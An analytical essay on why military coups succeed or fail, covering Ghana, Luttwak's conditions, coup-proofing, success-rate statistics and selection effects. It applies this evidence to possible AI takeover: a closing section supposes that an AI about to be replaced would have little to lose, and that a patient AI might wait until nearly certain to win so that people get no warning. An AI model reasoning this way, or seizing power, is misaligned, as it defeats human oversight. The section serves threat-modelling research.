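The interviews give better evidence of what officers were thinking. Ghana's army and police overthrew the country's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, in 1966, and more coups followed. Singh's book describes seven later cases in detail and sorts them by the plotters' level in the military hierarchy.

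| Year | Level | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Middle | Officers tried to overthrow the junta that had replaced Nkrumah | Failed |
| 1972 | Middle | Colonel Ignatius Acheampong overthrew the elected prime minister, Kofi Busia | Succeeded |
| 1975 | Top | Acheampong purged other officers and concentrated power in his own hands | Succeeded |
| 1978 | Top | Senior officers forced out Acheampong, and General Fred Akuffo took over | Succeeded |
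| May 1979 | Bottom | Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings led a mutiny | Failed |
| June 1979 | Bottom | Soldiers freed Rawlings from custody and overthrew Akuffo | Succeeded |
| 1981 | Bottom | Rawlings overthrew the elected president, Hilla Limann | Succeeded |

Most of the officers Singh interviewed said they had chosen the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and because they felt responsible for their soldiers and didn't want them killed for a lost cause. Their accounts are the best direct evidence for his theory, and they also explain why so few coups turn into serious fighting. But the officers were speaking years later, and one who backed a coup out of ambition may prefer to remember that he was protecting his men.

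Rawlings's first coup attempt of 1979 failed in May, and his second brought him to power three weeks later. The army's weapons can't have changed much in that time, but his trial had made him and his complaints famous. A supporter of the election model would say that he had become more popular. Singh could reply that soldiers now knew that other soldiers had heard of him too, and both explanations could easily be true.

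Rabinowitz has doubts about two of the other cases. One is the 1967 attempt, which Singh says nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the messages going out and created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from resisting. It collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. To Rabinowitz, this shows that loyalty mattered more than coordination. Singh could reply that these officers must have expected the coup to fail. But without separate evidence of what they expected, the same reply could explain any failed coup, and the theory could never be disproved.

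Her other complaint is about 1975, which was a self-coup. Rulers like Acheampong often purge their officers, and scholars don't usually count these purges as coups. She is right, and the case doesn't fit Singh's own rule that a successful coup must produce a substantively different government. It was also a weak test of his theory, since nobody would have expected a purge by a sitting ruler to look like either a battle or an election.

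The selection of cases is a wider problem. Two of the three coups from the bottom in the book succeeded, although such coups usually fail. Singh also stops in 1981, leaving out several later failed attempts to overthrow Rawlings. Rabinowitz suggests that these failed because his government was popular. If so, they would support the election model.

### Whether Ghana and the Cold War are typical

Orbach criticises Singh's choice of countries and dates. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and the eighth is Moscow in 1991. The list of 471 attempts starts in 1950, so it leaves out the many coups in Europe, China and Japan between the wars and gives heavy weight to Africa and Latin America during the Cold War. Singh's conclusions might therefore describe coups in newly independent states with weak institutions better than they describe coups in general.

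Anderson thinks that a country where bloodless coups are normal needs a different analysis from one like Chile, where the 1973 coup was a complete break with the past. Officers in the first kind of country have seen how their colleagues behave in a coup and can make a reasonable guess about the next one, while those in the second have little experience to base a guess on.

Studying a single country has advantages. Ghana's coups took place within 15 years in the same army, so differences in military tradition or colonial history can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. Singh would also have found it very hard to carry out such thorough interviews in seven countries. But evidence from Ghana alone can't show how strong the effect of expectations is elsewhere.

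Orbach gives some evidence on that from two attempts well outside Singh's period. In February 1936, Japanese lieutenants and captains with more than a thousand soldiers murdered several political and military leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. The officers then became timid, and were almost paralysed whenever they met a senior officer. Once the coup had stalled, their allies among the generals withdrew support. The army turned against the rebels on the third and fourth days, and the rebels' soldiers deserted.

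On 20 July 1944, the German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army was with them. This swayed many officers for a few hours, while nobody was sure whether Hitler was alive. But the plotters failed to take the radio stations. Late in the afternoon, propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, and even some of the plotters' supporters began to desert them. Orbach thinks that ideology, which Singh's theory plays down, mattered a great deal in both countries. But these officers changed sides within days or even hours, as the news about who was winning changed.

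## Which people and units have to defect

In a real army, some defections matter far more than others, unlike in the example of the 1,000 companies, where only the number of commanders who joined mattered. A colonel with a battalion on a distant border could change sides with little effect in the capital, while the commander of the president's bodyguard might bring down the government on his own.

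The few people who launch a successful coup are therefore usually well placed to do so. Some can give orders that thousands of others are used to obeying, some work close to the ruler every day, and others control a unit that anyone organising resistance would need. This fits Albrecht and colleagues' finding that officers who already belonged to the political leadership succeeded in about three-quarters of their attempts.

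### The state as a machine

Luttwak explains the importance of position by comparing the state to a machine. A modern state has a large staff of officials, soldiers and police who keep their jobs when the government changes. They work in departments with fixed chains of command and normally carry out orders that come from the right office at the right level.

Plotters take advantage of this habit twice. During the coup, they use the part of the state they control to seize the offices that direct the rest. Afterwards, they rely on everyone else to go on obeying those offices. Luttwak thinks people in a remote district will obey whoever sits at its headquarters, as long as that person can pay salaries and has links to the capital. Even officials who dislike the coup can help it just by coming to work, and opposing it would put them at risk.

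He thinks a coup is very difficult in the most advanced countries, where officials have their own idea of which orders are proper. It may also be impossible in a few very small states, whose officials are too close to the ruler. His examples are Botswana, Lesotho and Swaziland, but Lesotho is a poor one because its army overthrew the prime minister in 1986.

Singh's officers try to work out who is winning before they choose a side, while in the other account they act like parts of a machine. Both accounts can be true of the same army. A private or a tax clerk mostly does what his superior tells him, while the superior makes the kind of calculation Singh describes. A commander who defects may therefore bring hundreds of people who never made a decision of their own. This obedience has limits, and the soldiers of the Japanese rebels of 1936 deserted them.

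### Luttwak's conditions for a coup

Luttwak lists three conditions that a country must meet before a coup is possible:

1. Only a small part of the population takes part in politics.
2. The country is substantially independent of foreign powers.
3. It has a political centre that plotters can seize. If there are several centres, they must be identifiable, and none can belong to a closed group such as a hereditary ruling caste.

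Luttwak uses "taking part in politics" to mean only a general understanding of how political life works. He thinks plotters could seize power in Britain but would soon lose it, because the public and the civil service know what makes a government legitimate and would act to restore a legitimate one. In a very poor country, he expects most people to see a coup as one set of distant rulers replacing another. He allows for exceptions in rich countries after a long economic crisis, a lost war or years of unstable coalitions. One exception was France in 1958, when the army in Algeria seemed close to drastic action and Charles de Gaulle returned to power on his own terms.

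The second condition is about power outside the country. Hungary's revolutionaries of 1956 gained control of the army, the police and the radio, but the old government had depended on the Soviet army, which they couldn't seize in Budapest. In South Vietnam's 1963 coup, the most important defection may have been that of the United States. Before moving against President Ngo Dinh Diem, the generals asked through an intermediary whether the Americans would report them to him, and learned that they would not. In October the United States halted economic aid, and the CIA stopped paying for the special forces under Diem's brother, which were the regime's main source of direct power. Diem and his brother died in the coup at the start of November.

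Luttwak advises against a coup wherever a great power has significant forces. Yet he admits in a footnote that the large American force in South Korea doesn't seem to have influenced the 1979 coup there. The effect of foreign troops probably depends on whether they will fight for the government, as the Russians did in Niger in 2026.

Nigeria shows why the third condition matters. In January 1966 a group of young officers had to attack in two places, because Ahmadu Bello, the ruler of the Northern Region, dominated the whole federation from his own capital. They killed both Bello and the federal prime minister, but had too few forces to cover both places. The army's most senior officer, Major-General Johnson Aguiyi-Ironsi, then took power with the help of the police and the civil service. The young officers had removed the leaders, but officials and soldiers were more willing to obey a general.

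### Capturing the leader

A captured ruler can't call for reinforcements or rally supporters, and his troops have less reason to keep fighting. His captors can also use him to persuade others. In 2020, soldiers in Mali seized President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta and made him read his resignation on television.

Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, examined what happened to the leader in 387 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. He counted a leader as captured if rebels held him at any point, even if he later escaped, but not if they only surrounded him. His model controlled for other factors, such as whether a general led the coup. For an otherwise typical attempt, the estimated chance of success was about 84 per cent if the plotters captured the leader and 25 per cent if they didn't.

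The gap probably overstates the effect of capturing the president. Plotters who already have half the army behind them can reach the president more easily, and many of them would have won anyway. Matthews's controls for the leader's rank and the size of the army can only partly correct for this.

He also estimated that a presidential guard outside the army's command reduces the chance of capture from 56 to 28 per cent. Even when a general led the coup, such a guard reduced the chance from 69 to 39 per cent.

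These figures allow a rough estimate of what a guard is worth to a ruler, on the assumption that it affects the outcome only by preventing capture:

- **With a guard:** 0.28 × 0.84 + 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.42
- **Without a guard:** 0.56 × 0.84 + 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.58

The guard would reduce the plotters' chance of success from 58 to 42 per cent, if capture accounts for the whole gap between 84 and 25 per cent. That is a large effect for a unit that may be only a small part of the armed forces.

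One of the two cases Matthews compares is the November 1960 coup attempt in Saigon, three years before President Diem's death. Rebels seized the broadcasting stations and the army's headquarters and closed the airport. But Diem's guard held the palace long enough for two loyal infantry divisions to arrive, and the rebels surrendered.

Bangladesh's president, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, had no such guard in August 1975. He distrusted the army and had built up a rival militia of 30,000 men, but it wasn't guarding his house. Two army battalions under junior officers moved into Dhaka early in the morning. One group of soldiers broke into the house and killed him, while others surrounded the militia's stations to stop it from deploying.

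Forethought gives no real example for its statement about "just a few battalions", but this case is one. Two battalions brought down a government whose militia was many times their size. They also met Forethought's condition by keeping the militia from stepping in.

### When the protectors are the plotters

Matthews left out coups that the presidential guard had helped to plan, because a guard can't protect a leader it is trying to overthrow. This makes sense for his question, but it means that his figures apply only to loyal guards, and a president can't be sure in advance that his guard is loyal.

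In Niger in July 2023, the presidential guard detained President Bazoum. Its commander, Tiani, didn't have to fight his way into the palace, and any rescuers would have had to attack the building with Bazoum inside.

Luttwak warns that the forces nearest the ruler are potentially the most dangerous to him. Rulers therefore often put a son or nephew in command of them and recruit from their own clan or ethnic group. Spying on these forces also helps, but the spies are in the best position to join a plot. Syria under Bashar al-Assad had five competing intelligence services, so any agent tempted to join a plot had to worry that a fellow plotter worked for one of the others.

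In South Korea in 1979, General Chun's advantage was control of the security services. The United States had pressed for the merger that created his Defense Security Command so that the army, navy and air force would coordinate better against North Korean commando raids. Two years after the merger, the head of the country's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead. Chun investigated, judged and condemned the army's chief of staff. He could present the arrest as part of a murder investigation, whereas an infantry general who arrested his own commander would have been committing open mutiny.

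### Dividing the armed forces

Keeping security agencies separate is one form of coup-proofing. Another is setting up armed rivals to the army, which political scientists call counterbalancing. Saudi Arabia does this on a large scale. Luttwak puts its army at about 100,000 men and its National Guard, which recruits from tribes loyal to the royal family, at about 125,000.

Democracies also have several armed services but encourage them to cooperate. According to Luttwak, rulers who fear coups set up no joint headquarters and discourage or forbid contact between the forces. Officers from different forces who attend the same birthday party may face interrogation.

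Using worldwide data on security forces and 16 case studies, De Bruin (2018) concluded in *Preventing Coups d'état* that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist. If the plotters win, they may disband a rival force or reduce its status. She found less support for the explanation that plotters can't safely talk to enough commanders beforehand. The Strategy Bridge reports that 12 of her 16 cases were failed coups and that the threat to rival forces explained the results much better than coordination problems did.

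De Bruin's explanation adds officers' job security to Singh's. Plotters can't win over an officer just by making victory look likely if he expects to lose his job under the new government. He gains little by joining them, so he may fight even when he thinks the coup has a good chance of succeeding.

But De Bruin found no reduction in the number of coup attempts, and a new security force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. An earlier paper of hers, described in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*, concluded that counterbalancing often provokes the coups it is supposed to prevent.

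De Bruin found in her 2020 book that the risk of a coup attempt depends on the type of force a ruler creates. New popular militias and intelligence services were followed by more attempts, while presidential guards and militarised police made no statistically significant difference. Ghana's Nkrumah may have been unlucky, since he created a presidential guard and the army overthrew him anyway. De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

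Other researchers disagree about whether coup-proofing deters attempts. A reviewer of De Bruin's book, writing on the website of PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, says their own research also gave little reason to think counterbalancing prevents coups. But Powell, who helped compile the coup list, concluded in his doctoral dissertation that coup-proofing is effective. Part of the disagreement may be about terms, because coup-proofing includes much more than creating rival forces. A ruler can also pay soldiers well or promote officers from his own ethnic group.

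Better equipment may deter coups too. In *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022) found that between 1979 and 2019, armies with more armoured vehicles relative to their manpower were less likely to attempt coups. This would be surprising if coups were battles, since tanks help in seizing a capital. Choulis and colleagues think officers hesitate because fighting between armoured units would be so destructive if the army split.

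Counterbalancing makes armies less effective, according to research cited by Choulis and colleagues. Forces that aren't allowed to talk to one another are bad at fighting together, and Luttwak blames this for many Arab defeats that foreign observers attributed to incompetence. South Korea's merger, by contrast, was meant to improve the country's defences, but it also removed an obstacle to Chun.

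Rival forces can also make civil war more likely even without a coup. In *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, Powell (2017) describes how this can happen and tests the explanation on authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011. Such regimes often have elite units that could defeat a rebellion in the provinces, but a ruler who fears a coup hesitates to send them away, so rebels have more chance to grow stronger.

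### How much civilians matter

Luttwak expects most civilians in poor countries to stay out of a coup. Singh also gives them little part in deciding who wins, since his theory is about what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. Salah Ben Hammou's research seems to contradict both of them. In *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug* (Baker Institute, 2024), he examined 242 successful military coups since 1950 and found some kind of civilian support in 189, or 78 per cent. In most of the others, members of a junta removed their own leader, so soldiers were already in charge.

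Some of these civilians helped start coups. Political parties built secret cells in the armed forces before the coups in Bolivia in 1952, Iraq in 1963, Afghanistan in 1978 and Sudan in 1989. Others helped afterwards. When West African governments threatened to reverse Niger's coup in 2023, a civilian movement called M62 organised rallies for the junta, and thousands of people joined a militia to defend it.

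The count can't show that civilian support makes coups succeed, because it leaves out failed coups. If 78 per cent of those also had civilian support, that support may have made no difference to who won. The category is also very broad. It includes parties that planned a coup and people who demonstrated for it after it had succeeded, and some of the demonstrators may simply have been backing the winner. Luttwak notes that people in Accra cheered Nkrumah's enemies in 1966 as happily as they had cheered him shortly before.

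Singh may therefore still be right about the first hours, when soldiers have the weapons and little time to decide. Ben Hammou's evidence is more relevant to what happens before and after. He argues that soldiers are unlikely to attempt a coup unless they expect some civilians to support them. If so, civilians have already influenced which coups take place before the events that Singh's theory explains. Luttwak also thinks well-organised civilians can cause trouble for a new government, for instance by striking or by closing the shops in a city where most people buy food daily.

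Even thousands of civilian supporters don't replace the officers at the centre of a coup. The parties with secret cells also needed members inside the army. Before they acted, Tiani already commanded the palace guard, Chun commanded the security services, and the junior officers in Dhaka commanded two battalions. A coup can start with very few people, but they must already hold positions of command. This would be just as true if the plotter were an AI.

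## What a fifty per cent success rate shows

Plotters who hold the right positions seem to have good odds. Of the 457 attempts that Powell and Thyne list from 1950 to 2010, 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses their updated list, counts 491 attempts up to 2023, of which 245 (49.9 per cent) succeeded. These totals will change, because Powell and Thyne announced "substantial revisions" when they added the August 2026 attempt in Niger.

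The fifty per cent success rate covers only groups that attempted a coup, and groups with poor chances usually don't attempt one. It therefore doesn't show that any small group that wants to seize a state has an even chance.

### Where and when coups happen

The number of attempts varies enormously between regions, while the success rate varies much less. These are Powell and Thyne's figures for 1950 to 2010:

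| Region | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

Europe's low rate means little, since two more successes would have raised it to half.

A few countries account for many of the attempts. Bolivia had 23, Argentina 20 and Sudan 17, according to *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*. Roughly half of the world's countries have had at least one since 1950, according to the LSE student project *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* Dictatorship alone doesn't explain the difference, because Mexico had no coups during its authoritarian period from 1917 to 2000.

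Coups were most common in the 1960s, and 1966 had 18 attempts, more than any other year. *Political Fragility* (Aya and Tucker 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, counts 308 attempts from 1970 to 2023, of which 148 succeeded. Subtracting these from the totals for 1950 to 2023 leaves 183 attempts and 97 successes from 1950 to 1969. Attempts fell from about nine a year in the earlier period to fewer than six in the later one, but the success rate fell only from 53 to 48 per cent.

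Coup plotters have sometimes seemed to be getting more successful. Powell and Thyne noticed that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. For Africa, allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts 11 successes and five failures from 2020 to December 2025, though Noon Post reports at least ten successes and seven failures since 2020. These numbers are too small to show much. If each attempt had an even chance of success, 12 or more out of 18 would still succeed about one time in eight.

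How often people attempt coups depends heavily on the type of government. In the data in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, military regimes accounted for 5.6 per cent of country-years (one country in one year) but over 22 per cent of coup attempts. Regimes built around one strongman accounted for 13 per cent of country-years and 23 per cent of attempts, while dominant-party regimes accounted for 22.6 per cent of country-years and only 16.7 per cent of attempts. Yet about half of the attempts succeeded under each type of regime.

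Coups are rarest in rich, long-established democracies. A rough calculation from estimates by Baker and colleagues shows how rare. Their model gives each country an index and converts it into a probability using the normal distribution. An average country scores about −1.42, which means a 7.8 per cent chance of a coup attempt in a given year. (This is on the high side, since their data include conspiracies.) Three changes lower the index:

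- **Ten times the income per person:** 0.40
- **A regime that has lasted 100 years longer:** 0.65
- **A score 15 points higher on a 21-point scale of democracy:** 0.18

A country with all three advantages scores −2.65, which means a 0.4 per cent chance, or about one year in 250. But Baker and colleagues found no clear sign that any of the three makes an attempt more likely to fail once it has begun.

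### How caution raises the success rate

All this is to be expected if plotters choose their moment carefully. In that case, the fifty per cent figure results from a selection effect, because the recorded attempts are not typical of all the attempts that could have been made.

Suppose a group has a probability p of success. Compared with doing nothing, success gains it G and failure costs it L. Launching a coup is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, so the group should launch only if

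p > L/(G + L).

If the gain from success, G, equals the loss from failure, L, the threshold is one half. It rises to three-quarters if L is three times G and falls to one-quarter if G is three times L. The commander in the earlier example followed the same rule, so he joined a coup only when the probability was above 0.7.

Now imagine 1,000 groups that would like to overthrow their governments. Of these, 950 have a 5 per cent chance and 50 have a 50 per cent chance. Success is worth slightly more to them than failure costs, so the threshold is just under one half and only the 50 launch. About 25 succeed, and a list of coups shows a success rate of 50 per cent. The average chance across all the groups is much lower:

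(950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.50) / 1,000 = 0.0725, or 7.25 per cent.

Next, suppose governments get better at protecting themselves, and the chances of success for 40 of the 50 strong groups fall to 5 per cent. The number of attempts drops from 50 to ten, but half of those still succeed. Something much like this has happened since the 1960s. A steady success rate is therefore no evidence that governments are as easy to overthrow as they used to be, because better protection would reduce the number of attempts instead.

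Nobody knows how many would-be coup groups there are or what their chances would be, so the real average could be well above or below 7.25 per cent. There are some signs of selection in who launches coups, though. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) lists 474 coups, and high-ranking officers are the largest group among the leaders, although every army has far more privates than generals.

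The selection effect could also explain why coup attempts are rare in rich democracies. Baker and colleagues assume in their model that an attempt takes place whenever a successful coup would benefit those who join, however strong the government is. They therefore have to attribute the rarity of attempts in these countries to the small benefit a coup would bring. Officers in Denmark or Canada may well see little to gain, but they may also hold back because they know that hardly anyone would obey them. Baker and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations with their model.

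### Capozza's model

Capozza builds a theory around plotters' choice of when to act in *When Coups Win*, a 2026 working paper in economics. It treats a coup as a coordination problem within the elite and makes these assumptions:

- A small core of plotters moves at the first moment when its chances justify the risk of hanging.
- A person's weight in deciding the outcome comes from arms, command over others and closeness to the centre of power.
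- The winners purge the losers, but purging is costly to the winners too.

If a group's chances improve gradually and it acts as soon as they are good enough, nearly every attempt begins with a chance of success close to the plotters' threshold, L/(G + L). The success rate should then reveal that threshold, which reflects how plotters weigh risk against reward and does not depend on how strong governments are. Without this assumption about timing, some groups would launch with a 90 per cent chance and pull the average up. Capozza argues that the threshold's independence from government strength is why the success rate stays near one half even as attempts become much rarer.

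The formula gives one half only if G and L are about equal. The overall rate is also an average of very different groups, since elite officers succeed about three-quarters of the time and combat officers less than a third. On Capozza's reasoning, elite officers would have to lose about three times as much from failure as they gain from success, while combat officers would have to lose less than half as much as they gain. This is plausible, because a defence minister already has a great deal to lose and a frustrated major can rise a long way. But ministers may also get better opportunities than majors.

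Chances don't always improve gradually either. A president's trip abroad can suddenly make a coup much easier. Other plotters can't wait for good odds. Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's president, Milton Obote, in 1971, when Obote was trying to remove him from his command. Suppose a plotter values success at 10, failure at −10 and being purged at −5. If he will be purged unless he acts, he gains 15 by succeeding and loses 5 by failing, compared with doing nothing. He then needs a 25 per cent chance of success to justify a coup, instead of the 50 per cent he would need if doing nothing were worth 0.

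Capozza claims that numbers have "zero marginal product", meaning that adding people without weapons, command or access to the centre of power does not improve a coup's chances, and that "a mass mob is not a small coup". This fits the importance of position, but crowds can contribute to a coup indirectly. UNDP's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026) describes how protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar on 25 September 2025. The government survived them until 11 October, when part of an army unit called CAPSAT sided with the protesters. Three days later, the unit announced that it was taking power. The crowds could not remove the president by themselves, but the unit might never have turned against him without them. Baker and colleagues also found that more protests are associated with more coup attempts.

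### Purges and fear

In many collective efforts, people hold back and hope that others will take the risks. Capozza argues that the threat of a purge changes this in coups. Whoever wins may purge people who stayed neutral, so they are better off choosing a side early. A reputation for savagery can therefore help plotters, but only up to a point.

The earlier example of the commander shows both effects. He originally gets −1 for waiting, whoever wins, and +2 for joining a successful coup. Suppose the plotters are known to be vengeful, so that a coup victory leaves everyone who didn't join 2 points worse off. Suppose next that they are so brutal that even their allies are in danger, which lowers the payoff for joining a successful coup to −1.

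| The plotters' reputation | He prefers joining to waiting if the coup's chance is above |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 |
| Vengeful towards everyone who didn't join | 0.58 |
| Dangerous to their allies as well | 0.78 |

Moderate fear makes him join sooner, but extreme fear makes him more reluctant than he was at the start. Capozza takes this to its limit, where the ruler is safe from coups because terror has left a state that is not worth seizing or ruling.

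Capozza also concludes that indiscriminate terror brings regimes down, while selective terror protects them. One likely reason is that an officer who may be purged whatever he does has little to lose by joining a plot, while an officer whose ruler punishes only disloyalty can stay safe by remaining loyal.

These results about purges are deduced from the model, and nobody has yet tested them against real purges. Capozza's explanation of the success rate has more support, because the rate has stayed near one half while attempts declined. But these facts were well known before the model existed, and a model designed to explain them was bound to fit. A better test would be whether plotters launch coups at worse odds once they clearly have more to gain or less to lose, for instance after their country abolishes the death penalty for treason.

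Testing the claims about purges would be harder. Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators purge their rivals when the risk of a coup is temporarily low, such as just after a successful coup, because the rivals are then least able to strike back. If so, few coups would follow purges even if purges did nothing to prevent them. This is another selection effect, since rulers choose when to purge just as plotters choose when to attempt a coup.

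### Plots that never reach the list

Some groups decide to act but are caught before they can. Of the events that Powell and Thyne rejected from earlier lists, 167, mostly plots and rumours, involved no overt attempt to seize power. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers for an alleged plot, and nobody can know whether they would have attempted a coup. Counting all 167 as failures would reduce the success rate from 49.7 to 36.4 per cent.

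The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* does record conspiracies. From 1945 to early 2026, it lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Successes are 54 per cent of the coups that plotters launched, but only 41 per cent of all 1,161 events. The line between an attempt and a conspiracy isn't always clear, and the Cline Center (2020) reports moving one Brazilian case from attempt to conspiracy. The totals also change, and a single update in 2025 added 94 events.

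Neither 36 nor 41 per cent is the true success rate. Governments invent some plots, and some real plotters would have lost their nerve. On the other hand, no list includes plots that the government never discovered and the plotters dropped.

Guinea-Bissau's army reportedly stopped an alleged coup plot shortly before the election of 23 November 2025. On 26 November, senior officers reportedly detained President Umaro Sissoco Embaló, who was soon in exile. UNDP describes both events, but under Powell and Thyne's rules only the second can count as a coup attempt. If the first plot was real, one of the two plots that month succeeded, but Powell and Thyne's list would show a success rate of 100 per cent.

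Early discovery may also help explain why the coups on record started small, because governments may have caught more of the bigger plots before they launched. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away. A plot known to 20 people then has a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of staying secret, while a plot known to 100 people has a 13 per cent chance. Even if large plots were as common as small ones, far fewer of them would survive long enough to launch.

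### Applying the record to a new kind of plotter

The number of successful coups is more informative here than the success rate. Plotters removed 245 governments between 1950 and 2023, more than three a year, regardless of how many other groups never made an attempt. This supports the claim that insiders have often seized states, at least in the kinds of country where most coups happen.

The success rate, by contrast, is very weak evidence about an AI that tried to seize power. It reflects the choices of people who could expect prison or execution if they failed. An AI system might have much less to lose, especially if, in a position like Amin's, it was about to be replaced by its developers anyway. If the groups in the example had so little to lose that the threshold fell to 4 per cent, all 1,000 would launch. The success rate would drop to 7.25 per cent, but the number of successes would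 rise from 25 to about 72.

A patient AI with a lot to lose might instead wait until it was almost certain to win. People would then get no warning from failed attempts, and years without an attempt would not show that one would fail.

Coup plotters can also learn from hundreds of earlier coups, often in their own country. The first AI to consider a takeover would have no precedents for its own position and could badly misjudge its chances. It might be overconfident and fail by acting too early, or be too cautious and miss an opportunity that people never knew it had.

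## Why coups with enough force still fail

In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry tried to seize power. They commanded more force than almost any other coup plotters, but they gave up within three days. So weapons and high office aren't always enough. Singh argues that a coup also needs a shared expectation that it will win, and the attempts below test how well that explanation holds.

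| Attempt | What the plotters controlled | What they lacked | When expectations turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 1936 | More than a thousand soldiers and much of central Tokyo | The emperor's approval | When the emperor ordered his generals to crush the revolt |
| Germany, July 1944 | The Berlin headquarters of the reserve army | Hitler's death and the radio stations | Late on the first afternoon, when the radio announced that Hitler was alive |
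| Soviet Union, August 1991 | The army, the KGB and the interior ministry | Boris Yeltsin, whom they failed to arrest, and troops they could trust | On the second night, when they called off an attack on parliament |
| Turkey, July 2016 | Tanks, fighter jets and the state broadcaster | The president and the army's top commanders | When the president appeared on television by phone |
| South Korea, December 2024 | The presidency, the police and several military commands | Men willing to use force on lawmakers | When parliament voted, about two and a half hours after the start |
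| Benin, December 2025 | State television, briefly | The president and most of the army | During the first day, as loyal and foreign forces fought back |

### Moscow, August 1991

The plotters included the Soviet vice-president, defence minister Dmitry Yazov, KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov and interior minister Boris Pugo. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, announced that he was ill and sent tanks into Moscow. But they let Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia (the largest Soviet republic), reach the Russian parliament building, where he organised the resistance.

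In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, the plotters had much more power than Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side was better at spreading its version of events, much of it misinformation. It convinced the public, the politicians and the army that the plotters were decrepit old men without support and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters lost confidence and became almost certain that their troops would disobey an order to storm the parliament, so they cancelled the attack at the last moment. In Singh's theory, plotters usually use this tactic against the government.

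Rabinowitz, in her review for The Strategy Bridge, calls Moscow a "least-likely" case, meaning one that looks especially hard for a theory to explain. Singh found that coups from the top usually succeed, and this one had the support of the top military leaders. She finds his explanation of its failure compelling. The failure certainly counts against the battle model, but there are at least three other ways to explain it:

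- **Legitimacy.** Yeltsin had won Russia's presidential election two months earlier with 57 per cent of the vote, and nobody had elected the plotters. Rabinowitz suggests that, in general, plotters may be able to get a convincing message across only if people already regard the government as illegitimate.
- **Fear of blame.** Soviet troops had killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989 and in Vilnius in January 1991, and the army took much of the blame while politicians avoided it. A commander who remembered this might refuse to attack a crowd even if he expected the coup to win.
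- **Real defections.** The head of the air force opposed the coup, the head of the paratroops kept in touch with both sides, and officers of the KGB's Alpha unit were unwilling to storm the parliament. Some of what Yeltsin's side claimed was therefore true, and the plotters may have judged their position correctly.

Singh can accept the third explanation, though it leaves less for misinformation to explain. Fear of blame is harder to fit with his argument, because an officer who won't shoot civilians whatever the odds isn't basing his choice on what he expects others to do. But once other officers hear of his refusal, they have a reason to think the coup will fail. So expectations can explain how refusals spread through an army, but the first few may need a different explanation.

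### Turkey, July 2016

The Turkish general staff later said that 8,651 soldiers, about 1.5 per cent of the armed forces, had taken part in the coup attempt. On the night of 15 July, the plotters sent tanks into the streets, attacked targets in Ankara from the air and occupied the state broadcaster, TRT, where a newscaster read out their anonymous statement.

Singh told the radio programme On the Media that the plotters should have shown their faces. When a general announces on television that he is taking charge, people assume he wouldn't run such a risk unless he expected to win. Game theorists call this a costly signal, which is believable because sending it would be too risky for someone in a weak position. A newscaster reading under orders risks nothing by claiming the coup has won, so officers learn little from the claim.

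The plotters had also failed to capture President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. For a while he still seemed to be losing, and Twitter users spread rumours that he was flying over Germany and asking for asylum. Then he appeared on the private channel CNN Türk by video call from a phone and asked people to go out into the streets. Angry crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters.

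Rabinowitz uses the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey against Singh, because the plotters took over TRT, CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet* and still lost. The order of events weakens her objection, since according to Singh the plotters shut down CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had spoken on it, so they didn't control the national media at the critical moment.

The plotters didn't control the top of the army either. The chief of the general staff refused to join, and they held him prisoner. The commander of the First Army, based in Istanbul, said on television that only a small group was involved. This fits Singh's theory well, since the commanders best placed to make the coup's success look certain were publicly contradicting it.

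The crowds fit Singh's theory less well. Singh thinks that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup and that civilians matter only if they can influence officers. Orbach replies that civilian resistance played a large part in defeating this coup. The crowds could have affected the outcome in two ways. Live pictures of people climbing on tanks showed undecided officers that the coup was in trouble, which is the kind of effect Singh's theory describes. The crowds also forced soldiers to choose between killing civilians and stopping, as in Moscow. Nobody can say which effect was larger, because the president, the generals and the crowds all came out against the plotters within a few hours.

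### South Korea, December 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television shortly before 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. Political scientists classify this as an attempted self-coup, according to the German research institute GIGA. Self-coups are becoming more common, according to an Asia Times article by the compilers of the coup dataset Colpus.

Yoon was already president, but he needed to keep the National Assembly from meeting, because a majority of its 300 members could legally oblige him to end martial law. He seemed to have enough force. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances and more than 200 soldiers went in around midnight, according to I-CONnect, the blog of a constitutional law journal.

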